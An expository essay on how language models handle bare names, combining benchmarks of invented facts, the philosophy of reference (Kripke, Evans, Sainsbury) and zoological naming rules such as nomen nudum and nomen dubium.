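# How language models should treat entities that exist only as names

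## Names, bearers and recorded facts

Many people, organisations, works and organisms are known only by name. A biologist may publish a species name without describing the animal, making the name a *nomen nudum*, or "naked name". A catalogue may list a play whose text is lost. A firm may appear once in a trade directory, or an engineer once in a list of several hundred contributors. Editors and archivists have long had to decide what to write about such names. Users now also ask about them when talking to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A particular weakness of these models is that they can produce a founding date or birthplace as fluently when nobody ever recorded one as when it is widely published.

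A name's bearer is the person or thing it stands for, if there is one. A name is attested if it appears in a source that someone made independently of the conversation, so a user typing it into a chat does not count. The record is all such sources taken together. A bare name is an attested name for which the record contains no other information about the bearer, or almost none.

Suppose an 1887 directory lists "Tolley & Marsh" among the rope-makers of an English port and gives no other details about the firm. A reader who has seen the entry asks an assistant, "When was Tolley & Marsh founded?" A bad answer would be, "Tolley & Marsh was founded in 1862 by Edward Tolley and supplied rigging to the merchant fleet." A good answer from an assistant that can search would be, "I found only one mention of the firm, in an 1887 directory's list of rope-makers. It gives no founding date. The firm was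 probably trading by then, but I can't tell you when it started." An assistant without search should say that it has no information about a firm of that name, and that this doesn't suggest the firm never existed.

A reader is unlikely to catch the bad answer because everything in it suits a Victorian rope-maker. The question also invites it, because "When was X founded?" is a presupposing question, one that takes the bearer's existence for granted. Tests using fabricated names, which are plausible names that somebody makes up for a test or a hoax, give some idea of the scale. When Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked six small open-weight models what such names meant, the models treated them as real 33.4% of the time. That percentage is an invention rate, the share of questions about bare or fabricated names that a model answers with made-up facts. Papers usually call it the hallucination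 rate, but that term is also used for a different calculation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark whose questions do have answers, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that are not correct.

### Four questions inside one answer

The words "founded in 1862" settle four separate matters at a stroke, and the reader cannot see which of them anyone has checked:

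- Is the name attested?
- Does it have one bearer?
- Which facts about the bearer does the record contain?
- What does this particular model recall?

A single source is enough to show that a name is attested, but no search can quite rule it out. Jung and Gonen discarded every candidate name that occurred in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), yet they warn that some of the remaining names may belong to real things that the collection missed or that got their names after its 2023 cutoff.

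An attested name may have several bearers. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how widely 36 models recognize about 4,700 people and things. They had to attach a short description to every name, because "Wei Zhang" alone does not identify a particular person. Without a description, a model has to choose a bearer, and Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, found that models of that time tended towards preferred readings of ambiguous names and applied their knowledge inconsistently. A name may also have no bearer, as when a compiler misreads an entry or plants a false one. A *nomen dubium*, a species name that biologists cannot confidently tie to any one species, falls between these cases.

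What the record contains depends on the documents and not on the model. Even a bare name usually comes with some context. The date of the directory, the town and the heading "rope-makers" are all evidence about Tolley & Marsh, and a good answer uses them.

Recall, by contrast, differs from model to model. Li and Shi's strict standard for it is recognition, which requires the model to state at least one specific, true fact about the bearer that nobody could guess from the name or the question. Restating the question does not count, and neither does an accurate biography of somebody else with the same name. A name is unfamiliar to a model when the model recalls nothing about its bearer, whatever the record holds. The closest cases to bare names in Li and Shi's data are engineers whose names appear only in long author lists. The average recognition rate was 9% for engineers credited on the GPT-5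 system card, OpenAI's published account of that model and its safety testing, compared with 40% for ordinary working researchers. Fictional people, included as a check, scored 2% or less.

A refusal can blur the same four questions. The researcher Martin Monperrus asked a series of models about himself. GPT-5.1 returned two false facts. A Qwen model replied that there is no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true, since he is not famous, but counts it as another kind of failure because the reply gave him no information. It sounds like a finding about the world, but it came from a gap in what the model could recall.

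### Five statuses

Taken together, the answers to the four questions put a name in one of five positions.

| Status of the name | Example | What a right answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Documented and known to the model | Geoffrey Hinton, whom every model that Li and Shi tested recognised | States the fact |
| Documented but unfamiliar to the model | Martin Monperrus, for a model that recalls nothing of him | Admits the gap as the model's own, and looks him up if it can |
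| Bare name | A firm that survives only as a line in a trade directory | Reports the line and what follows from it, and says that no source found gives the date |
| Attested name with no settled or no real bearer | "Delta Air train crash", which Jung and Gonen printed as an example of an event that never happened | Explains the doubt, the rival bearers or the fabrication before any facts |
| String attested nowhere | A name that a tester's program generated a minute ago | Says that no source found contains it, and asks where the user met it |

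A name's status can change over time. "Delta Air train crash" was not recorded anywhere when Jung and Gonen's program put it together. Now that they have published it, a search can find it, and it may well be familiar to a model trained on their paper. Which names are familiar also changes with every new model.

The easiest cases are names the model can recall facts about and strings that no source contains. The model only has to state the facts it recalls. A search for a string that no source contains usually returns nothing, and Jung and Gonen noticed that this often leads commercial assistants to abstain correctly.

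The three statuses between them are hard because the available evidence is misleading. A model without search recalls nothing about a documented but unfamiliar person, just as it recalls nothing about most bare names and most fabricated ones. If it replies "There is no such person", it will be right about a fabricated name but wrong, and perhaps insulting, about a real person. A search for a bare name does return a match, which proves only that the name is attested but can be mistaken for confirmation of everything else in the reply. Where the bearer is unsettled, a model can have a good source for every statement and still be wrong, because it has combined the career of one Wei Zhang with the birthplace of another. Making a model more cautious in general would not fix all these problems, since denying that a real firm exists is as much an error as inventing a founder for it.

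### How a model produces facts, and invents them

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until those probabilities fit the training text. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can then state from its weights without looking anything up. To make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is", the weights must encode something about France. But they do not contain a list of sourced statements that the model could search to see whether an entry exists.

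After "Tolley & Marsh was founded in", the most likely next word is a year or a place, because years and places nearly always follow "was founded in" in the training text. If that text included a history of the firm, the right year gets most of the probability. If not, the probability spreads over the years that would suit a partnership of rope-makers. The probabilities sum to one in both cases, so the model always has something to pick, and the sentence reads the same whether the model knew the year or guessed it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes invented facts to training that requires a model to always guess the next word.

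*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) reports this behavior in the Pythia models, a family of older open models whose training text is public. The researchers gave the models unfinished sentences, such as "X was founded in", with a place as the missing word. They used both real names and made-up ones that rarely or never occur in the training text. A simple classifier could tell the real names from the made-up ones using the models' internal activity. A pattern of activity that differs between names that are common in a model's training text and names that are not is a familiarity signal. Despite this signal, the models overwhelmingly preferred a specific place, even when the researchers offered a vaguer wording that was true. The Pythia models never had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the result describes the habit that such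 training has to overcome.

Later training partly overcomes this in assistants. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. Internal features that respond to well-known names suppress this circuit. When the researchers artificially activated those features for "Michael Batkin", a person unknown to the model, it repeatedly answered that he plays chess. The suppression can also misfire without interference, when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Bare names seem especially prone to this, because a contributor list that hundreds of websites copy could make a name familiar without attaching any facts to it.

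Recall also fails for facts that the weights do hold. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce 2,150 Wikipedia facts in their original context, and then whether they could answer differently worded questions about them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall was much worse for rarely visited subjects than for popular ones. Reasoning before the answer recovered a good part of the loss. A model's failure to recall a fact is therefore weak evidence about what is on record, and letting the model think again about a documented name is worthwhile. For a bare name, this can backfire, because there is no stored founding date to recover and further reasoning can only produce more inferences from the name and the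 question.

The resulting errors are usually called "hallucination", a word researchers use loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose to reserve it for confident wrong answers and to count expressions of uncertainty separately. They call a hallucination a confabulation when no rewording of the question produces the right answer and the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. This scheme works well for documented but unfamiliar names but fits bare names awkwardly, because it needs a right answer to compare with, and nobody can show that Tolley & Marsh did not open in 1862. That date is an error because nothing supports it. "Invented fact" is the safer term, meaning a specific statement about the bearer that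 rests on no source, whether or not it happens to be true.

Abstention means declining to supply the requested fact, with or without saying why. When the model does hold the fact, abstaining withholds a correct answer. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1, answering without lookup, abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that the model should instead give its uncertain answers with a hedge that matches its actual confidence. This seems right for a half-recalled fact about a documented person, but it is poor advice for a bare name, because "possibly 1862" suggests a faint memory of a document that doesn't exist.

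### What looking things up changes

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, such as through a web search or database query, and giving it to the model before it answers. The model still writes token by token, but it can now copy a date from a page instead of producing one from its weights. It can also find evidence on whether the name is attested, how many bearers it has and what the record contains, which it cannot establish from its weights. Systems that match names to database entries use the label NIL for a name that fits no entry.

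Yona and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as one of control. With retrieval, the model doesn't have to store every fact, but it must still judge when to search and how far to trust what it finds. Jung and Gonen add that the model may still invent details when a rare term returns a few matches, that a search in a language other than English may miss things that exist, and that hospitals or security agencies may not allow searches. For a bare name, even a perfect search finds only the directory page, which has no date to copy.

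## Whether a name can refer when nothing else is known of its bearer

The 1887 directory names Tolley & Marsh but gives no founding date. Most people would say that anyone who repeats the name is talking about the firm. Philosophers say that the name refers, meaning that it stands for one particular thing. They have long asked how a name can refer when the speaker knows nothing else about the firm, and the answer affects how to interpret a language model's output. If speakers must know something about a thing to refer to it, a model that uses a name correctly has shown some knowledge of the bearer. Otherwise, it has shown only that it has encountered the name.

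### Description theories

Description theories hold that a name refers to its bearer through something the speaker believes about the bearer. Bertrand Russell's example was Bismarck. On Russell's account, as Sainsbury (2025) describes it in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, later speakers can think of Bismarck only under a description such as "the first chancellor of the German Empire", because they have never been acquainted with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the theory's appeal is that it can handle cases that are difficult for John Stuart Mill's view that a name's meaning is its bearer. On Mill's view, a name without a bearer would seem to have no meaning.

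Relying on one description is risky, since Aristotle might never have taught Alexander. The "cluster" version uses many descriptions at once and lets them vote. Philosophers usually credit it to John Searle, although Zvolenszky, in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that he held a different view. Its best-known statement comes from an opponent, the philosopher Saul Kripke, who lectured on names in 1970. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, broke the theory into six theses, and four of them matter here:

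1. A speaker associates with the name "X" a cluster of properties, namely everything the speaker believes about X.
2. The speaker believes that one of these properties, or several together, single out one individual.
3. If exactly one thing has most of the properties, counted by weight, then that thing is the bearer.
4. If the vote produces no single winner, the name does not refer.

In the vote, each property has a weight, and a candidate's score is the total weight of the properties it has. The bearer is the one candidate that scores more than half of the available weight. If a name has no descriptions attached, every candidate scores zero, so by the fourth thesis the name does not refer.

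Kripke argues that a name cannot supply its own description, such as "the firm called Tolley & Marsh", because this is circular. Someone who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not yet picked out anybody. *Description Theories of Names* reports that Searle and the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson accepted this restriction and required at least one identifying property that avoids the circularity.

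A directory entry does a little better than "Glunk", because it gives a trade, a town and a year. But a busy port may have had a dozen rope-makers in 1887, so these properties might not single out one firm. Adding "the one that the directory lists as Tolley & Marsh" makes the description unique, but only if the compiler was already referring to some firm. Strawson allowed this kind of borrowing, provided that the chain of borrowers ends with someone who can identify the thing without borrowing, so on a description theory a bare name refers only by relying on someone else's ability to identify its bearer.

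Kripke objects to the view that a speaker's belief about where he got a name determines what it refers to, because speakers forget or misremember their sources. Suppose a man learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but believes he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. If his belief determined the reference, he would be talking about the spy. A language model without search is in a worse position than this man, because its weights keep no list of sources.

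### Kripke's chain of speakers

Kripke's main argument is that people often refer successfully in ways that one or another of the theses rules out. An ordinary person may be able to say only that Richard Feynman is a physicist or something. The speaker knows that this description fits thousands of people, yet still uses the name to refer to Feynman. Many people who have heard of Giuseppe Peano believe only one thing about him, that he discovered certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If so, the third thesis implies that these people are referring to Dedekind when they say "Peano", and that their belief is true of Dedekind rather than mistaken about Peano.

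Jonah comes closest to a bare name. The biblical scholars Kripke consulted treated the fish, the mission to Nineveh and every other detail of the story as legend, but still held that Jonah was a real prophet. His contemporaries may not have called him "Jonah" either, since Hebrew has no "J" sound. Without the stories, we have only an altered form of his name and his occupation, about as much as the directory gives for Tolley & Marsh. The fourth thesis would imply that Jonah never existed because nobody did what the book describes, but whether he lived is a separate question.

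Kripke replaced the vote with an account of how names spread. Parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name passes from one speaker to the next. A later speaker refers to the original bearer because a chain of communication connects them, even if the speaker remembers none of its links. Each new speaker must also intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

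On this account, the name "Tolley & Marsh" can refer without any descriptions attached to it. If the partners gave their name to the directory's canvasser and the compiler printed it, a reader who repeats it in good faith refers to their firm. Whether the name refers then depends on how it got into the directory rather than on what the speaker believes, but readers can rarely tell from the page how it got there.

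Kripke declined to call his picture a theory, partly because he saw that a chain of uses can lead back to someone the name does not refer to. Uses of "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to him. In another case, a teacher tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, using a name he thought of on the spot that happens to be his neighbour's. Kripke doubted that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour. Similarly, a program that writes test questions by combining common first names and surnames will often produce the name of a living person, but the question is not about that person in any useful sense, and finding someone with that name does not show that the question had a subject.

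### Evans on those who know the bearer and those who repeat the name

Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that a name can come to refer to something else even when each speaker means to use it as others did. Marco Polo heard "Madagascar" from people who used it for a place on the African mainland. He meant to follow their usage but thought they meant the island, and later speakers followed him. The name now refers to the island, although no one decided to change its reference. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. Sainsbury notes that the history is disputed and that an invented example would do just as well.

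Evans concluded that a name's bearer is the main source of the information speakers associate with the name, wherever the chain began. Sainsbury defends a version of Kripke's account by counting names differently. On his view, Marco Polo tried to join an existing practice, failed, and accidentally founded a second one, so there are two names with the same spelling, and neither has changed its bearer. Both solutions need evidence that a bare name lacks. If a clerk copied "Tolley & Marsh" against the wrong premises, an investigator would have almost no information to trace to its source, and nothing else in the record would show that a second practice had begun.

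Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) draws a more useful distinction for this question, between a name's producers and its consumers. Producers deal with the name's bearer, can recognise it and keep learning about it. Consumers pick the name up from others and can pass it on, but they depend on producers for new information. The partners of Tolley & Marsh, their customers and their neighbours were producers. They are all dead now, and the name survives only among consumers, including the reader of the directory and the assistant the reader asks.

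Consumers can repeat what producers reported and reason from it, but they cannot add new information, such as who the founder was. "Founded in 1862 by Edward Tolley" reads like something a producer might have reported, but no producer did.

Evans also came to think that a person may be able to refer to someone without being able to think about him. In his example, a man in a pub overhears a conversation about "Louis", who is in fact Louis XIII, and asks what Louis did next. The man may refer to the king, but he cannot think about him because he cannot tell him from other people. Sainsbury rejects this distinction. Students who hear in a first lecture that David Hume was an eighteenth-century philosopher can write essays about Hume, and no examiner could separate the essays that express thoughts about him from those that merely refer to him. Sainsbury seems to have the stronger case about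 ordinary learners. Judging models doesn't require settling the question, because both philosophers agree that it is easy to acquire the use of a name, and Sainsbury insists that a speaker may refer to someone without knowing that he has.

### Empty names and "X does not exist"

Some names have no bearer at the start of the chain. Sainsbury lists several kinds: fictional names, such as "Holmes"; names that rest on a mistake, such as "Vulcan", for a planet that astronomers wrongly inferred; names invented to deceive, such as "Major William Martin"; and names given in advance to something that never comes to exist, such as a baby a couple planned but never conceived. Trade directories could contain examples of the last three. A typesetter might misread "Folley" as "Tolley", a publisher might plant an entry to catch copyists, and two men might announce a partnership and then quarrel before it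 opened.

The sentence "Tolley & Marsh does not exist" therefore has several possible meanings, and each needs different evidence:

- The firm has closed. For a business of 1887 this is very likely and says nothing about whether it was real.
- No firm matches what people report of it. Kripke compares the remark that the Jonah of the book never existed, which a historian can accept while believing in a real Jonah.
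- The name never had a bearer. Keith Donnellan, who developed a historical account of names at about the same time as Kripke, explained this meaning in "Speaking of Nothing" (1974). The denial is true when the history of the name ends in what he called a block, such as a storyteller's invention or a mistake, with no bearer beyond it.

On Donnellan's account, the third denial is hard to justify, because somebody has to trace the name back and find the block, such as a proof sheet that shows the typesetter's error. Lacking a description of the bearer is not a block. If it were, "Feynman" as most people use it would be close to an empty name. The cluster theory, taken literally, makes a speaker's complete ignorance of a firm a reason to say that there was no such firm. Assistants make the same mistake when they recall nothing about a person and reply that the person doesn't exist.

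A denial limited to a particular place or record is safer. Yablo (2013) quotes Kripke's observation that, whatever bandersnatches (creatures from Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse) may be, there are certainly none in Dubuque. One can know this without knowing what would count as a bandersnatch. Likewise, a researcher who has read the whole 1891 directory can state that it lists no Tolley & Marsh without knowing what Tolley & Marsh was.

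Logicians also need a rule for ordinary statements that contain empty names. One option is negative free logic, which treats every simple sentence containing an empty name as false. Sainsbury explains it with Evans's example "Julius", a name for whoever invented the zip. If a committee invented the zip, "Julius" has no bearer but remains intelligible. Under this rule, "Tolley & Marsh was founded in 1862" is false if the entry was a hoax, but only unsupported if the firm was real.

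### Whether a model's words refer

These theories were all made for human speakers, and whether they extend to language models has been in dispute since about 2021. A common argument against extending them is that a model receives only strings of symbols, whose arrangement cannot by itself determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the strings come with histories. They imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same words after reading them in a one-sentence article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano (Kurt Gödel proved the theorem), even though that sentence is all he has ever read about Peano.

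Luke knows nothing about Peano, so knowledge of Peano can't be what separates him from the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to his membership of a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history, so the question is whether the model belongs to the community too. Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual objections to its membership unconvincing, but claim no decisive argument of their own. The condition they take most seriously is a thin intention, which need not be conscious, to use words as the community does. They leave open whether models have this intention, which small children have and ants obviously lack.

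Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone does not determine what it refers to. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to a lookalike liquid on another planet, because only H2O figures in the history of the word on Earth. But oxygen figures in that history just as much, since wherever there is H2O there is oxygen, so something else has to explain why the word does not refer to oxygen. Ostertag points out that Kripke's own account also relies on each speaker's intention to keep the reference, which Mandelkern and Linzen's shortest route leaves out.

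The objection also applies to firms. The history of the entry "Tolley & Marsh" involves a business, but it equally involves two partners, a ropewalk and a painted sign. One reply is that the compiler meant to list businesses, and that this intention determines what the printed entry refers to. That seems right for the entry, but it doesn't settle whether a later copy keeps the reference when whatever made the copy has no intentions. Ostertag accepts that a model's outputs could refer if models can have the relevant intentions, or if reference does not require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

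Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already argued for the second possibility. They think existing theories of reference build in human peculiarities, and propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information in its training data. Their proposal is close to Evans's view and has the same difficulty with bare names, which come with very little information.

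Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that only the speaker's intention decides whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment on a given occasion. They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. They argue that models lack even implicit intentions of the right kind, since training teaches them only which tokens tend to follow which. They conclude that model outputs have what they call ersatz meaning, where readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them.

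One objection to Cappelen and Dever concerns shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but according to this objection, a model has a single vector (a list of numbers) for the name. If that vector's dominant source is a famous boxer, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. This premise is too simple, because a word's vector starts out the same in every sentence, but each layer of the network mixes in information from the surrounding words. "Muhammad" therefore has different vectors in a bank letter and a boxing report. Having different vectors doesn't amount to having intentions, however, so the larger argument survives. The problem of shared names also remains when "Wei Zhang" appears without further detail in a list of contributors, because the surrounding names do little to indicate which Wei Zhang is meant.

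A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this to show that a text can refer even if the machine that produced it had no intentions. They call such reference derivative and argue that a model's new sentences can have it too, if the model takes its words from human text and is causally sensitive to what makes that text intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model is sensitive only to statistical stand-ins. If people had used the same sentences with entirely different meanings, training would have produced the same model. That is probably true, but a photocopier would also have produced the same copies, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning.

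The harder case is a name that the model coins. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts under it. The model described "Marion Starlight", a revolutionary who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description points to Robespierre. Earlier texts are unlikely to have used "Marion Starlight" for him, so the name probably did not inherit its reference from them. In a second version, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but did not test it at length.

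Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a name coined by a model could refer because of the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers during training, its makers, the user or the reader. They doubt all four, though they find the reader the most promising. The user's intentions, for example, can't explain the reference if a random process generated the prompt. They then turn to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should count coined names as some evidence that models have intentions.

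"Marion Starlight" is the opposite of a bare name, with plenty of description and no history. Kripke allowed for such names. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders, and the description fixed the bearer. The model may also have coined "Edward Tolley" in the bad answer about the rope-makers, and that name too comes with a description, "the man who founded Tolley & Marsh in 1862". But the facts about Marion Starlight come from the record of a real life, and there is no such record for Edward Tolley. A model can coin names that refer, but that doesn't give an invented founder's name a bearer.

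Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the question in the form that Mandelkern and Linzen gave it. They argue that it is people who refer, not words, and that people do so through mental structures that models lack. They add that the argument from history works for names and terms such as "water" but not for "here", "us" or "democracy". Still, they see a problem with denying any link between outputs and the world, because a model's biography of Peano would then be true or false only under some reader's interpretation. They propose that an output can be about a subject without referring to it. It is about whatever the same sentence would be about if a human had written it. This weaker notion seems to be enough for checking facts.

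### Consequences for judging an answer

If a model's words can inherit their reference, a model that writes "Tolley & Marsh were rope-makers" refers to the firm, even if it knows as little about it as Luke knew about Peano. The model can get the name from the user's message, so correct spelling, a suitable verb and a natural "the firm" later in the paragraph are no evidence that it knows anything about the bearer. Li and Shi's recognition standard is the right kind of test on this view, since it requires something that a consumer of the name could only have got from a producer.

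Inherited reference also makes invention more serious. If the name in the answer refers to its bearer, then GPT-5.1 made false statements about a real man when it invented facts about Martin Monperrus. The excuse that the model was only producing plausible text would be no better than Luke's excuse that he was only repeating an article.

If models cannot inherit reference because they lack the necessary intentions, they can still report that other people use the name. "An 1887 directory lists 'Tolley & Marsh' under rope-makers" is accurate if the directory contains that entry, whether or not the firm ever existed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny literal meaning even to this sentence when a model produces it. But they accept that readers often gain true beliefs by treating a model's outputs as meaningful, and a reader who treats this sentence that way will gain a true belief if the entry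 is there. An invented founding date offers no such benefit, whether or not models can inherit reference.

The theories also support asking the user about a name that a model cannot identify. For Kripke, the bearer depends on where the user got the name, and for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an ambiguous name means whatever its user intends. An assistant cannot determine either from its weights, but the user often knows and may be able to produce the directory, contributor list or email in which the name appeared.

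## How biologists, historians and registers label bare names

A user who produces the directory or the contributor list has shown that the name is attested. Several professions routinely have to decide how much more they can conclude from such a page. Zoologists have written the strictest rules for this, while literary historians and company registrars follow looser conventions. Database designers have had to turn similar distinctions into marks that a program can store. All of them separate the status of a name from what is known about its bearer, but outsiders easily misread their labels as statements about the bearer.

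### Naked names in zoology

The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) issues the code for animals' scientific names. A name that meets the code's conditions for publication is "available", meaning that it is eligible to be the correct name of a group of animals. A *nomen nudum* is a name that fails Article 12 or Article 13 of the code, depending on its publication date.

ICZN's *Article 12. Names published before 1931* requires such names to have a description, a definition or an "indication", meaning one of a short list of substitutes, such as a picture of the animal or a reference to an earlier description. A locality, host, label or specimen does not count by itself. Suppose that an author in 1880 named a tapeworm and recorded its host fish, the harbour and the museum that kept the specimen, but never described the worm. The name is a *nomen nudum*, but it is hardly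 a bare name, because the record gives three facts about the worm.

ICZN's *Article 13. Names published after 1930* is stricter, and a picture alone is no longer enough. The author must state in words some characters that are supposed to distinguish the animal, cite such a statement, or expressly propose the name as a replacement for an available one. Two invented species in the article show how formal the test is. The description of *Aus bus* includes a DNA sequence of 1,021 base pairs that supposedly sets the species apart, and the name passes. The description of *Aus cus* says only that its DNA differs from a close relative's by 3.57%, and the name fails because a percentage does not state any character of the animal. For a new genus, the author must also choose a type species, which fixes what the genus name applies to, in the original publication.

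An available name can still come with almost no information. The blog post *publication availability and nomina nuda* (2012) gives a typical nineteenth-century description of a small black fly with a yellow thorax and red antennae, from North America. Names published with such descriptions remain available, although the words could fit many flies. Whether or not a name is available, its status is therefore a poor measure of how much is known about the organism.

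Anyone may later make a *nomen nudum* available, for the same animal or a different one, and the name then takes its author and date from the later publication. Hermann von Meyer published the name *Pterodactylus bucklandi* in 1832 for an English pterosaur, a flying reptile, without describing it. Thomas Huxley described the material in 1859. Henry Thomas therefore argues in a 2025 abstract, reproduced in Creisler's (2025) digest of the *Bulletin of Zoological Nomenclature*, that the name dates from Huxley, though authors often cite Meyer. If a user asks who named the animal, the answer should mention both Meyer and Huxley.

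### A well-known animal with a defective name

*Prestosuchus* was a large predatory relative of crocodiles that lived in what is now Brazil during the Triassic. Friedrich von Huene first printed the name *Prestosuchus chiniquensis* in 1933 without a description, which made it a *nomen nudum*. In 1938 he described the animal along with a second species, so the species names were no longer *nomina nuda*. Kischlat (2023) concluded in *A New Nominal Genus for "Prestosuchus" chiniquensis Huene, 1938* that the genus name still was, because Huene had not validly chosen a type species. He had only marked the first species "n. g. n. sp.", for "new genus, new species", which zoologists accept as a choice of type only in works published before 1931. Kischlat proposed the name *Huenesuchus* instead.

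By then, palaeontologists had been studying the animal for decades. Mastrantonio, von Baczko and colleagues (2019), in *The skull anatomy and cranial endocast of the pseudosuchid archosaur Prestosuchus chiniquensis*, listed ten specimens and described a complete skull. They scanned the skull in a hospital CT scanner and reconstructed the shape of the brain cavity, the first such reconstruction for any of the animal's close relatives. An assistant that took "*nomen nudum*" to mean "nothing is known about it" would deny these findings because of a missing type species.

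The label itself may be wrong, though correcting it would change nothing about the animal. In another abstract that Creisler reproduced, Pêgas, Bandeira and Silva replied in 2025 that the name is available from a 1976 work by Krebs and needs no replacement. Kischlat had rejected Krebs's choice of a type species because a later choice can repair only a genus that dates from before 1931. Pêgas and colleagues avoid this objection by treating Krebs, not Huene, as the author of the name.

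Kischlat's other complaint concerns the animal itself. He argues that nearly everything in the recent literature on *P. chiniquensis* describes a different species, and that only Huene's original material belongs under the name. If so, an answer about *Prestosuchus* could mix up two animals, as an answer about Wei Zhang could mix up two people. Someone has to compare the bones to settle this, because rules about publication can't.

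People on social media have argued that a skull from Harbin, China, the type of *Homo longi*, should take the older name *Homo daliensis*, after another Chinese skull, from Dali. *"Dragon man" prompts rethinking of Middle Pleistocene hominin systematics in Asia* (Bae, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces that name to 1981, when Xinzhi Wu wrote that the Dali skull "probably" represented a new subspecies, *Homo sapiens daliensis*. The species name seems to have first appeared in 2004, once, in a figure. The code does not accept names proposed conditionally after 1960, so neither version is available, although the defect differs from that of a *nomen nudum*. A search will find the name *Homo daliensis*, but a good answer would describe the Dali skull and explain that the name has no formal standing.

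### Doubtful names and the choice of a new type

A *nomen dubium* is, in the ICZN's words, "a name of unknown or doubtful application", though its author usually published it properly. A *species inquirenda* is a species whose identity is doubtful and needs further investigation.

These doubts arise because zoologists tie each species name to a type specimen, and the name's bearer is whatever species that specimen belongs to. This resembles Kripke's account of names, with the specimen at the start of the causal chain. The name can have a bearer even if the specimen is too poor for anyone to tell which species it belongs to.

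Joseph Leidy named *Troodon formosus* in 1856 from a single tooth, which he took for a lizard's. In 1924 Gilmore put a dome-headed dinosaur in the same genus because its teeth looked similar, and Sternberg separated the two in 1945. Philip Currie matched the tooth to dinosaur jaws in 1987, and *Troodon* became familiar as a small, large-brained predator. Later, researchers comparing teeth from Montana and Alberta could not reliably tell related species apart, and in 2017 Evans and colleagues suggested that the name might be a *nomen dubium*. The same year, van der Reest and Currie preferred *Stenonychosaurus inequalis*, a name from 1932, for some of the same animals.

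Varricchio, Hogan and Gardner (2025), in *Troodontid specimens from the Cretaceous Two Medicine Formation of Montana (USA)*, defend the older name, *Troodon*. They point out that the code expressly allows part of an animal as a type, and that the tooth that serves as the type of *Troodon* matched no known creature in 1856. The type of *Stenonychosaurus* is a badly weathered foot with a few other bones, and the one feature said to distinguish it also occurs in a dinosaur from Utah. They could score 27 features on that specimen and found no difference from their Montana skeletons, which suggests that both names refer to one species.

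The two sides interpret the same evidence about teeth differently. Similar teeth from two places may come from one species, as Varricchio and colleagues think possible, or several species may have had similar teeth, in which case Leidy's tooth could have come from any of them. The defence shows that *Troodon formosus* is a legitimate name and that its rival is no better founded, but not that the tooth and the skeletons belong to the same species. That may be why Varricchio and colleagues also want a new type specimen. They stress that calling a name a *nomen dubium* expresses an author's doubt and has no force of its own. An assistant should therefore report who holds the doubt and who disputes it.

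A neotype is a replacement type. ICZN's *Article 75. Neotypes* normally permits one only when no original type seems to survive and there is an exceptional need. The author must describe the search for the old specimen, show that the new one fits what is known about the old one, and choose one from as near the original locality as practicable. If the lost specimen turns up, it becomes the type again unless the Commission rules otherwise. If the original survives but nobody can identify it, the author must ask the Commission to set it aside.

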